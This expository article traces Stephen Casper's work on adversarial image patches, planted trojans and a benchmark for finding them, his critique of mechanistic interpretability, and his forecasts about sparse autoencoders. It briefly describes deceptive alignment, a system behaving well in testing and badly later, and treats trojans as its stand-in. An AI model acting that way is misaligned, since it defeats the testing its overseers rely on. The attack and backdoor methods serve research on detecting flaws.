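# Stephen Casper's turn from interpretability research to criticism of its practical value

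## Casper's early work on finding flaws in neural networks, 2021 to early 2023

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who did his graduate work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. He began in interpretability research, building tools that find faults in neural networks. In a sequence of blog posts in February 2023, he argued that the most ambitious branch of that field was giving engineers very little they could use. By April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI (2025), was describing his work as "technical AI governance". The change of emphasis drew attention because Casper had published interpretability tools of his own and tested them against other people's.

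### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers called weights that are set by training. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, so people can't simply read them to see how it works. Interpretability research tries to give people useful understanding of how a network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside. Casper described it in roughly those terms in a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, though he added that people in the field, himself included, use the word to mean whatever they want.

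AI safety researchers are interested in interpretability because the usual way of checking a network, scoring it on a test set of examples held back from training, can miss serious flaws. The score can stay high even if the network fails on unusual inputs that nobody thought to include, or if the training and test data share the same bias. Casper told Filan that interpretability was one of a few approaches that might characterise dangerous behaviour on such inputs. Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and badly later. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called such failures "virtually undetectable from black-box access alone", meaning by querying a model without seeing its internals.

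Three more terms run through his early papers. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network fail. In the classic version, faint pixel changes that look like noise to a person cause the network to misclassify an image with confidence. A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger in the input. Trojans are a convenient stand-in for deceptive alignment because a trojaned model also behaves normally until the trigger appears. A baseline is the existing or simpler method that a new tool must match or beat to count as useful. For example, an elaborate tool for finding a bug adds nothing if an engineer can find the same bug by looking through the test images.

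### Adversarial images that people can describe

Pixel-level adversarial examples show that a network is fragile but reveal almost nothing about what it has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues looked for more informative attacks. Their model was the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eyespots that startle predators. The eyespots work on many observers from many angles, and anyone can recognize them. A feature-level adversary is similarly an altered image that fools a classifier through a feature people can see and describe.

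To make one, Casper and colleagues started from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. Between its input and the finished picture lie intermediate layers of numbers, called latents, and changing these tends to change shapes, colours and objects where changing pixels would only add speckle. The procedure perturbs one latent layer, lets the generator finish the picture, and inserts the result as a square patch into an ordinary photograph. The photograph then goes through the classifier under attack. An optimiser adjusts the perturbation to bring the classifier's output closer to a chosen wrong answer, and the loop repeats with other photographs. In symbols, the optimiser looks for

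$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\,\mathrm{CE}(C(a),\,y)+R(a)\,\big],\qquad\text{where } a=A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation to the latents, $x$ is a source photograph drawn at random from a collection, $t$ is a random transformation (such as resizing), and $l$ is a random position for the patch. The function $A$ combines these into the altered image $a$, $C$ is the classifier, and $y$ is the target class, the wrong answer the attacker wants. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier grows more confident in the target class. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over photographs, transformations and positions, so a patch scores badly if it fools the classifier only on one photograph or only in the top left corner.

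The remaining term, $R$, is a regulariser, a penalty that steers the optimiser towards patches with properties people want. In its full form it is

$$R(a)=w_1\,TV(a)+w_2\,F(p)+w_3\,H(C'(p))-w_4\,\mathrm{CE}(C'(p),\,y)$$

where $p$ is the patch cut back out of the altered image $a$, and $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights that set how much each part counts. $TV$, total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it discourages noise. $F$ is the loss from a discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones; it is low when the patch passes for real. $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the guesses of a second classifier $C'$; it is low when the patch looks like one definite kind of thing. The last term carries a minus sign, so the optimiser gains when $C'$ does *not* recognise the target class in the patch. Without that term, an easy way to get the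 answer "fly" would be to draw a fly, from which nobody learns anything.

The main experiments used a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to sort pictures into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. Patches covered one sixteenth of the image. As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted in real pictures of the target class at the same size. The classifier's mean confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so a small picture of the target object had little effect by itself. The generated patches were far more effective, though their strength varied widely between target classes. They also printed the ten best patches from a batch of 100 and photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a banana and a toaster. Mean confidence in the target class was still 0.312 over the 90 photographs, with a standard deviation just as large.

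### Copy/paste attacks as a test

Patches generated to make a network mistake bees for flies repeatedly contained brightly coloured circles. A natural interpretation is that the network associates a bee plus colourful balls with a fly, but the patches might equally have worked through a faint pattern introduced by the optimiser, with the circles having no effect. Casper and colleagues remarked that developing an interpretation is easy and that the hard part is showing that it leads to useful understanding.

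They tested this interpretation with a copy/paste attack, which pastes one natural image into another to cause a misclassification that the interpretation predicts. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which has coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The traffic light photograph had not been optimised, so it could not contain a pattern tuned to this network. It shared with the generated patches only the feature that a person had identified and described, so the attack would most likely have failed if that description had been wrong.

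The evidence is weaker than this example suggests. For most of the attacks, the researchers allowed up to ten natural patches, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which the chosen patch worked best. The results show that such failures exist and that a person can find them from the generated images, but not how often interpretations reached this way are right. Casper and colleagues called the evaluation a proof of concept. A copy/paste attack also reveals nothing about the computation that leads from coloured circles to "fly". Casper conceded to Filan that saying a class of inputs fools a network is a kind of interpretation, but perhaps not a "particularly rich or mechanistic" one.

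A follow-up method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), automated the search. It generates synthetic patches as before, searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activity inside the target network, and keeps the ones that fool the network best. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used it to reproduce all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of. Results were mixed when the source and target classes had little in common. In 100 attempts to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source images, although 54% worked on at least one image.

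### The trojan benchmark

In the same 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues asked how often tools like these help people find a bug, a question the copy/paste attacks had left open. This is hard to measure with naturally occurring bugs because nobody has a list of them, so they planted their own. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a small number of altered examples mixed in, which gave it 12 trojans of three types. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any image a "bullfrog". Four responded to a visual style across the whole image, such as a jellybean texture. The last four responded to an object that was naturally in the scene, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork a "cicada".

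They first tried 16 attribution or saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's decision. The researchers gave these tools a large advantage by using images that already contained the trigger, then scored them on whether they highlighted the right spot. They compared the tools with an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

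The main test covered nine feature-synthesis tools, which build images from scratch to provoke a given output and so need no example of the trigger. Each tool produced ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine tools together. Besides feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE, the tools included TABOR, a trojan detector from security research; pixel-level adversarial patches; and four versions of feature visualisation, which synthesises images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. These versions combined two ways of encoding the image (Fourier and CPPN) with two choices of neuron (the output neuron for the target class, or neurons in an inner layer). The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged across the trojans of each type.

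| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Feature-level adversaries (2021 method) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries (fine-tuned generator) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
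| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |

People scored highest, at 49%, when they saw the images from all the tools together, but the lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. That average combines a success rate of about four in five on the natural-feature triggers with worse-than-chance results on the style triggers. Results for individual tools also varied widely. For the fork trojan, 98 of 100 people succeeded with the 2021 method, but only one of 100 did with the fine-tuned generator, a closely related method. Casper and colleagues concluded that the field should develop a set of complementary tools rather than look for a single best method.

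The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Casper's group designed the test and the three best single tools were its own. Most of the triggers were things a layperson could recognise, which suits tools that generate recognisable things. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gave entrants much the same hint for a later contest on the same benchmark. Casper and colleagues also warned that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice format make the test narrow, and that planted trojans are probably much easier to find than real bugs because the network learns them so strongly. The test also included hardly any mechanistic interpretability. The inner-neuron images came closest, and with the CPPN encoding they helped people less than images of the output neuron did (24% against 37%). Casper and colleagues took this as a sign that studying selected internal neurons is a hard way to learn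 about a network's overall behaviour. The result is suggestive, but it covers only a small sample of what mechanistic researchers do.

The contest, which ended in March 2024, offered $4,000 for the best method that beat 49%. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. They also reported that two of five entries correctly named all four extra secret triggers, but that methods still failed to identify style trojans.

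### The demand for practical tests

Casper's insistence on tests of this kind developed alongside the experiments. In 2022 he co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of research on the inner structures of neural networks, with Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho and Hadfield-Menell. In the benchmark paper, Casper and colleagues cited the survey to support two complaints, that researchers mostly evaluate interpretability tools by ad hoc means and that the lack of benchmarks is one of the field's main problems. Their trojan benchmark, an attempt to supply one, appeared in February 2023, the same month as Casper's critical posts. On the project's web page, they gave as their motivation that few interpretability techniques had proved competitive in practical applications.

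He gave Filan three reasons for putting engineering first. Very capable AI systems might arrive soon, in which case people would need working tools quickly. Most interpretability research in the safety community already went into basic understanding rather than engineering, so he wanted to move it back towards a balance between the two. The third reason, which follows most directly from the experiments, was that exploratory work may be valuable, but nobody can tell until someone applies the knowledge, whereas a benchmark gives at least a muddled signal of progress. He did not dismiss basic science, and he thought there were good proofs of concept. But when Filan asked about the field as a source of tools for diagnosing and fixing models, he said it was "not actively and reliably producing tools for this right now".

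## The 2023 case against mechanistic interpretability, and two tests of it

Casper built these complaints into a full argument in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), twelve posts that he published on the forum LessWrong in February 2023 and later extended. In the first post, *EIS I*, Casper (2023) argued that interpretability research, both inside and outside the AI safety community, was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted that the wording was bait. He could point to a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers, but he saw little sign of engineers using the results. He reasoned that if people want these tools to align very capable systems in high-stakes settings, the tools should already be helping with real problems.

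The second post illustrates his standard with a parable. In 2015 a Google image classifier labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix it. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, traces the neurons involved and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account, but when a colleague edits the network accordingly, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He notices that the training data contain very few black people, has the model retrained on better data, and mostly fixes the problem. Casper concludes that engineers should judge every method by whether it solves the problem better than the alternatives, and not favour it for being deep or difficult. One reader objected that early electric cars were also worse than petrol cars on almost every measure, and that young technologies may deserve to be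 judged more leniently.

To apply the standard, Casper proposed three tests of an interpretation. The interpretation should help someone predict how a system will handle new and interesting inputs, control the system by guiding edits to its weights, or replace the system with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it. His trojan benchmark tested prediction, and he thought the field rarely attempted anything comparable. He looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and found four. None had an evaluation he thought would convince an engineer. Four papers are a small sample, though he didn't handpick them. He also counted an earlier paper of his own among the weakly evaluated work.

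### Four charges

The sixth post criticised mechanistic interpretability as the AI safety community practised it, beginning with cherry-picking. A well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues displayed crisp synthetic images, each made to activate part of a network. Casper compared them with random examples from a public collection, which were much murkier. He had the same worry about circuits, the small sets of connected neurons or other components that researchers identify as carrying out a task. A large network contains so many possible circuits that someone who examines many and reports the tidy ones may be reporting coincidences. Casper admitted to putting flattering examples first in his own papers, but he objected to papers that rest their whole case on them.

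He also criticized the field for studying toy models and tasks. Researchers had worked out how networks detect curves, do modular (clock-style) addition, and continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. A person can easily write a program for any of these, which makes the mechanism easy to guess. But people use neural networks for tasks that nobody can write a program for. The researchers also didn't explain why they had chosen these tasks, so readers couldn't tell whether attempts at other tasks had failed. Casper called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

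His best example involved GPT-2 small, a real language model but an early and fairly weak one. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit that the model uses to complete sentences like "Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a bottle of milk to...", where the answer is "Mary". According to their explanation, the model finds all the names (Mary, John, John), discards any that appear more than once, and outputs the one left over.

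Casper then wrote a prompt in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The prompt ends with Bob giving roller skates to someone, and the model has to supply the name. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the published procedure would give "Alice", the only name that appears once. Casper checked that GPT-2 small gives the right answer, "Charlie". The model therefore has some way of identifying the recipient that the explanation leaves out.

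This doesn't refute the circuit. The model may well use it on sentences of the original kind and something else on Casper's, and one counterexample can't show how much of the ability the circuit leaves out. Casper praised the paper's ablation tests, in which the researchers disabled parts of the network and measured the damage. But he had another doubt, because other researchers had shown that simply deleting unhelpful weights can leave behind a subnetwork that performs a chosen task. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the whole network performs the task the same way.

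The third charge was that the work depended on human experts and would not scale. Someone has to come up with the mechanistic hypothesis, which Casper compared to the hard problem of writing a program from examples of its behaviour. Toy tasks hide that difficulty because the program is obvious. He concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. One commenter thought full automation was slightly too strict a standard, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. That seems right as a matter of definition, but in early 2023 the field had not met this lower standard either.

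Finally, Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability had produced no competitive tools. He asked readers to imagine that its researchers had greatly reduced a model's errors in a high-stakes setting by debugging it, or had found hundreds of copy/paste attacks. He suggested that readers would be impressed, but researchers using other methods had already done everything he listed.

Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments under Casper's opening post that a lack of useful tools would not worry him if researchers had a clear plan and were still building its missing pieces. He was more worried about people working from a rough sense that this sort of research had to help, which he thought was very common. Casper asked for an example of a clear plan. Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic researcher, offered Anthropic's work on superposition,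 the tendency of networks to store more features than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Nanda thought researchers had to solve or understand superposition before they could properly understand circuits in language models. This is a reasonable explanation of why the tools didn't exist yet, but it doesn't guarantee that they will follow once the obstacle is gone. Greenblatt himself thought it plausible that too much effort was already going into interpretability at the margin.

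### Exploration and verification

Casper described the work he criticised as valuable and as foundational to his own thinking, and he said some of the papers left little room for doubt about how the small networks they studied worked. He answered "Hell yeah we do" to the reply that researchers first "need to find out what the hell is going on". He wanted exploratory work to continue, but not to take up most of the field's effort. He also asked researchers to label such work as exploratory and to be able to explain how it might lead to something practical.

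He was less sympathetic to the hope of verification, which means proving from a network's internals that it will always or never do something. Adversarial examples show how unpredictable networks can be, so a claim about *all* inputs is very hard to defend. Computer scientists had worked on formal guarantees for neural networks for years, and their methods had not come into mainstream engineering use either.

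### Two networks with secret rules

In the seventh post, Casper set a challenge that addressed his complaint about streetlights, since the people doing the interpreting had not chosen the task. He trained two small networks on labelling rules that he had invented and kept secret, and invited anyone to recover the rules using mechanistic interpretability. This was a version of his replacement test. Entrants could use any interpretability tool, but to win they also had to give a justified account of the mechanism.

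One network was an image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper's rule labelled roughly half the images 0 and the rest 1, regardless of which digit they showed. The network agreed with the rule on 95.58% of test images. The other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, which took two whole numbers and output 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of all the possible pairs, and it scored 97.27% on the rest. He deliberately left both networks imperfect because real models rarely learn an exact, elegant solution. He and Nanda promised to donate $1,500 to charity if people solved both.

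Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did so by the end of May. For the image classifier, they started with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They compressed its activity into two dimensions and plotted the images, and the points formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 sat at the corner, and those labelled 1 lay along the arms. They then synthesised images to excite individual neurons and kept seeing either the numeral 1 or its photographic negative. Casper had published a picture of a handwritten "1" as a hint. That picture landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other.

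Their explanation was that 48 neurons detect resemblance to the hint image, 31 detect resemblance to its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. If either group of detectors fires strongly enough, the network outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. Casper's secret rule was to measure each image's distance from the hint image, adding up the differences in brightness pixel by pixel, and to label it 1 if the distance was small or large and 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had written down a different-looking score, but the two are nearly equivalent. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$ in an image and $c_i$ its brightness in the hint image, both from 0 to 1. If every pixel of the hint is fully black or fully white, then

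$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i| \;=\; \sum_i c_i \;-\; 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

The left side is Casper's distance, and the last sum is their score. The distance falls steadily as the score rises, so a middle band of scores corresponds to a middle band of distances. The match isn't exact, because real MNIST digits have some grey pixels at the edges. Their version of the rule agreed with the network's own labels on 96.2% of images.

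They also tested the mechanism by intervening on it. Disabling one group of detectors reduced performance to chance on the images that group was supposed to handle and barely affected performance on other images. They then used causal scrubbing, a method that swaps a component's activity for its activity on a different input wherever the swap shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. With all these swaps made at once, the network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels. Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

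Casper regretted the hint, though. One person had found the rule by playing with the model, without mechanistic interpretability. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the picture, but it plainly helped them, since they identified both arms of the V by plotting or inverting it. Only explaining the mechanism required interpretability tools. A simpler method recovered the rule equally well, which matters by Casper's standard.

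### The asterisk

The transformer ended differently. A transformer's attention mechanism decides how much information to move from each part of the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced those varying amounts with fixed averages, and the network still gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. With attention fixed, its main computation was roughly

$$\text{output } 1 \iff a_1(x)+a_2(y)>t_a \ \text{ and }\ b_1(x)+b_2(y)>t_b$$

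where $x$ and $y$ are the two input numbers and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are thresholds. The four functions $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are just lists of learned values, one for each number the network can receive. This simplified account matched the full network on 91.5% of inputs. In effect, the network had memorised the shape of the labelled regions in compressed form.

Casper's actual rule, which was nothing like this, kept a running score $z$, starting at zero. It added 3 if $x^2<200\sqrt{y}$ and subtracted 2 if $y^2<600\sqrt{x}$. It then rounded $x^{1.5}$ down to a whole number, divided that by 8, and added the remainder minus 5 to the score. If $y<133-x$ and $z<-3$, it added 5.5. The label was 0 if the final score was below zero and 1 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly read this rule off the weights because the network had never learned it. They did not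 regard that as a failure, because they had set out to understand the model, and knowing the original rule would not have helped them predict what it does.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because he had asked for the rule and hadn't got it. He took the result as evidence that the network interpolates, filling in new points from nearby training examples, rather than learning a program. If larger networks work the same way, searches for neat hidden algorithms will often find nothing. There would also be less reason to hope for new knowledge about the world from a trained model, because even an excellent account of its mechanism may not contain any. Casper still wanted to know why the transformer made its mistakes near the curved boundaries.

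A third researcher later proposed a different account of the same transformer, in which the network does have a coherent algorithm. If the input pairs are laid out as a grid, with a row for each value of $x$, groups of neurons colour the left part, the right part or the whole of each row. Four neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. The researcher also found that one attention component mattered more than the original solution implied, and argued that interpolation and a coherent algorithm can be compatible. The researcher was not certain of this account, and Casper thought the contrast between the two would make an interesting case study. The contrast is uncomfortable for the field because the first account had done well under causal scrubbing, among the strictest tests available, and it was still unclear which account better described a network with a single layer.

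### What two toy networks can show

Casper admitted he had expected both challenges to remain unsolved for longer. Several other people had told him they were stuck. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed about 24 working hours to find the basic solution to each, plus a few days of further tests. Existing methods could therefore explain networks on tasks the researchers had not chosen themselves, which is evidence against the strongest version of the streetlight charge.

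The successes don't carry over easily to other networks, even small ones. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that they had struggled to interpret ordinary MNIST models with one hidden layer. The neurons looked impossible to understand, and the team eventually moved on to language models. Casper's image classifier may have been easier to interpret because its labels depended on each image's resemblance to a single picture.

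The interpolation result is equally hard to generalise. The transformer saw half of all possible inputs during training, so nearly every new point had close neighbours with known labels. Interpolation works very well under those conditions, but a network given more varied inputs may be more likely to learn a general procedure. Casper also drew on theoretical work on how networks learn and the general difficulty of mechanistic interpretability, among other evidence, but his transformer adds only a little to it. His criticisms about scale and usefulness still applied, because both solutions took days of expert labour on tiny models and neither gave engineers a tool.

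Casper called the two challenges "completely toy" and said that future ones should not be. A commenter on his retrospective defended toy problems because they let researchers try immature ideas with little effort, isolate one difficulty at a time, and discard whatever fails to scale. Casper replied by citing his February argument that toy problems had helped make the field unproductive. The two positions are compatible if researchers do discard the ideas that fail to scale, but Casper argued that the field had too few benchmarks to do this.

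### How much an explanation has to explain

By December, some interpretability researchers had accepted part of the criticism. In the published dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the question with Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research. Nanda agreed that the work was not currently useful for anything people might want to do with models outside interpretability. He remained hopeful because models clearly contain some structure that people can understand, and because explaining an important part of a behaviour might be enough.

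The main disagreement was over how much is enough. A common measure replaces part of a model with the researchers' explanation of it and checks how much performance survives:

$$\text{share explained}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, or loss, measured when researchers knock the part out (usually by fixing its output at an average value), replace it with their explanation, or leave the model unchanged. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 small. His students could explain 77% of what it did, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. Greenblatt thought large models would need about 99%. He roughly calculated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5, the weaker model before it. Such an explanation might cover only what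 the weaker model could already do and miss whatever made the stronger one dangerous. The "Charlie" sentence showed a small gap of this kind, since an explanation can account for the easy cases and miss the more sophisticated ability.

Nanda called the point compelling but did not accept the 99% threshold. He thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models might lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. He conceded that one ambitious plan, listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive, would probably need around 99.9%.

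They also made an argument about baselines much like Casper's. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, suggested watching for neurons associated with deception while a model answers an innocent question. Greenblatt replied that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, would do this better without any reverse-engineering, and Shlegeris thought that just asking the model questions might work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay published earlier in 2023, had argued more generally that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Greenblatt thought the essay was too pessimistic about less ambitious ways of understanding a model's internals. He was willing to support mechanistic work for a while even if it performed worse than other methods, provided that researchers eventually compared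 them.

Nanda also hoped that much of the mess came from superposition and that better tools, namely sparse autoencoders, would clear it up. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Shlegeris found this coherent but said it needed a separate argument, since results that were poor because of superposition could not themselves justify optimism.

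## Forecasts about sparse autoencoders, and how the field responded, 2024 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Nanda hoped would untangle superposition, became the field's biggest bet in 2024. At any point in its calculations, a language model's internal activity is a list of numbers, $x$. An SAE rewrites $x$ as a longer list, $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to recover $x$ from $f$. A common version is

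$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is from $x$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity in $f$ so that the SAE represents each input with only a few active entries. Each entry of $f$ is a feature. If the method works, a feature responds to one thing that a person can name. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it most, and they can test the guess by turning the feature up or down while the model runs.

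Sparse autoencoders were attractive because nobody had to label data or decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When researchers strengthened its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the complete inventory that some people hoped for was a long way off. The training objective doesn't guarantee such an inventory either, because a dictionary of features can reconstruct $x$ well without matching the concepts the model uses.

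### Ten forecasts about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month. The full list survives in the text of a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

| What the paper would include | Casper's probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense | 99% | Yes |
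| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features, and beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model with its SAE in place loses abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No |
| Finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
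| Finding and manually fixing a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting anomalous inputs without having seen examples of them | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen because a suitable feature had turned up | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because earlier papers had already done similar things. He thought none of the three would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques.

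He then scored the paper, giving it $1-p$ points for each thing it did that he had forecast with probability $p$ and subtracting $p$ points for each thing it didn't do. The total is the number of these things it did minus the number he expected, or $3-3.74=-0.74$. He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, although he called it full of brilliant experiments.

The score is weak evidence of a disappointing paper. Casper did not publish an estimate of how much it would vary by chance, but one follows from his probabilities. If the ten events were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be

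$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}\approx 1.02$$

and a shortfall of 0.74 lies within that. On the same assumption, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven unlikely things would happen. In practice, a team that tested one practical use would probably have tested others, which makes the expected spread wider still.

Casper's forecasts were accurate. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), is about 0.022, though Casper didn't calculate it himself. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The first three forecasts were close to certain, which helped the score.

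Casper also judged the outcomes of his own forecasts. One reader asked why Anthropic's steering experiments, in which researchers turned features up or down, did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen edits to suit the features they had found. He said a fair test would start from a fixed list of edits and compare SAEs with the many existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. He admitted that this would be awkward, because an SAE needs a lot of computing before anyone can make an edit.

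Traders on Manifold bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market's creator presumed they had not, invited objections, and resolved it to "no" in June. That result is consistent with researchers having achieved up to four of the seven harder items.

### The charge of safety washing

In his thirteenth post, written on the day the paper appeared, Casper went beyond the forecasts and wrote that Anthropic's recent approach to interpretability "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". Safety washing means overstating how much work contributes to safety in order to improve one's reputation. He objected to sweeping claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the omission of earlier research on interpretations that look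 convincing but are wrong. He also complained that Anthropic did not submit the work to peer review and promoted each paper heavily.

Casper argued that this had consequences, and pointed to a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates by claiming that interpretability was solved. Commenters traced the claim to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had written that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. One replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that the problem was far from solved, and another concluded that a16z was misleading governments and had not itself been misled. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, but he still thought people should ask where the public gets such ideas, and that Anthropic's broad claims had probably contributed to this one.

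The a16z memo is poor evidence against Anthropic, since a firm that wants less regulation has its own reasons to call the problem solved. Casper's complaint about missing baselines doesn't depend on the memo, but the lack of baselines doesn't establish Anthropic's motive. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders could run many of the experiments Casper wanted but could not test whether SAEs scale to a large commercial model. Anthropic may have been doing the part that only it could do.

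### Higher expectations

Later in 2024, in the fourteenth post, Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification, where researchers assert an interpretation without testing it.
2. Basic science, where they use it to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations, where they do a useful type of task under conditions that favour the method.
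4. Useful engineering, where the tool does something useful that other techniques can't do, or can't do better.
5. Net safety benefit, where the tool reduces risk by more than it helps people build more powerful systems.

Casper put several recent projects high in the third tier. His favourite was a study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a small model. The task was a toy, but they did it without labelled examples that separated gender from what the model was supposed to learn, as engineers might have to in practice. Casper thought one study had just reached the fourth tier, a 2023 project in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He did not think any work had reached the fifth tier.

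He also made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, all of which required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was present in the SAE's training data, compared with 25% for a very similar forecast in May. He gave 20% each to finding new attacks and detecting anomalies; 15% each to fixing a harmful behaviour absent from the data, fine-tuning through features, and making arbitrary edits; and 10% each to adversarial training on features and making a model robust to unseen harmful behaviours.

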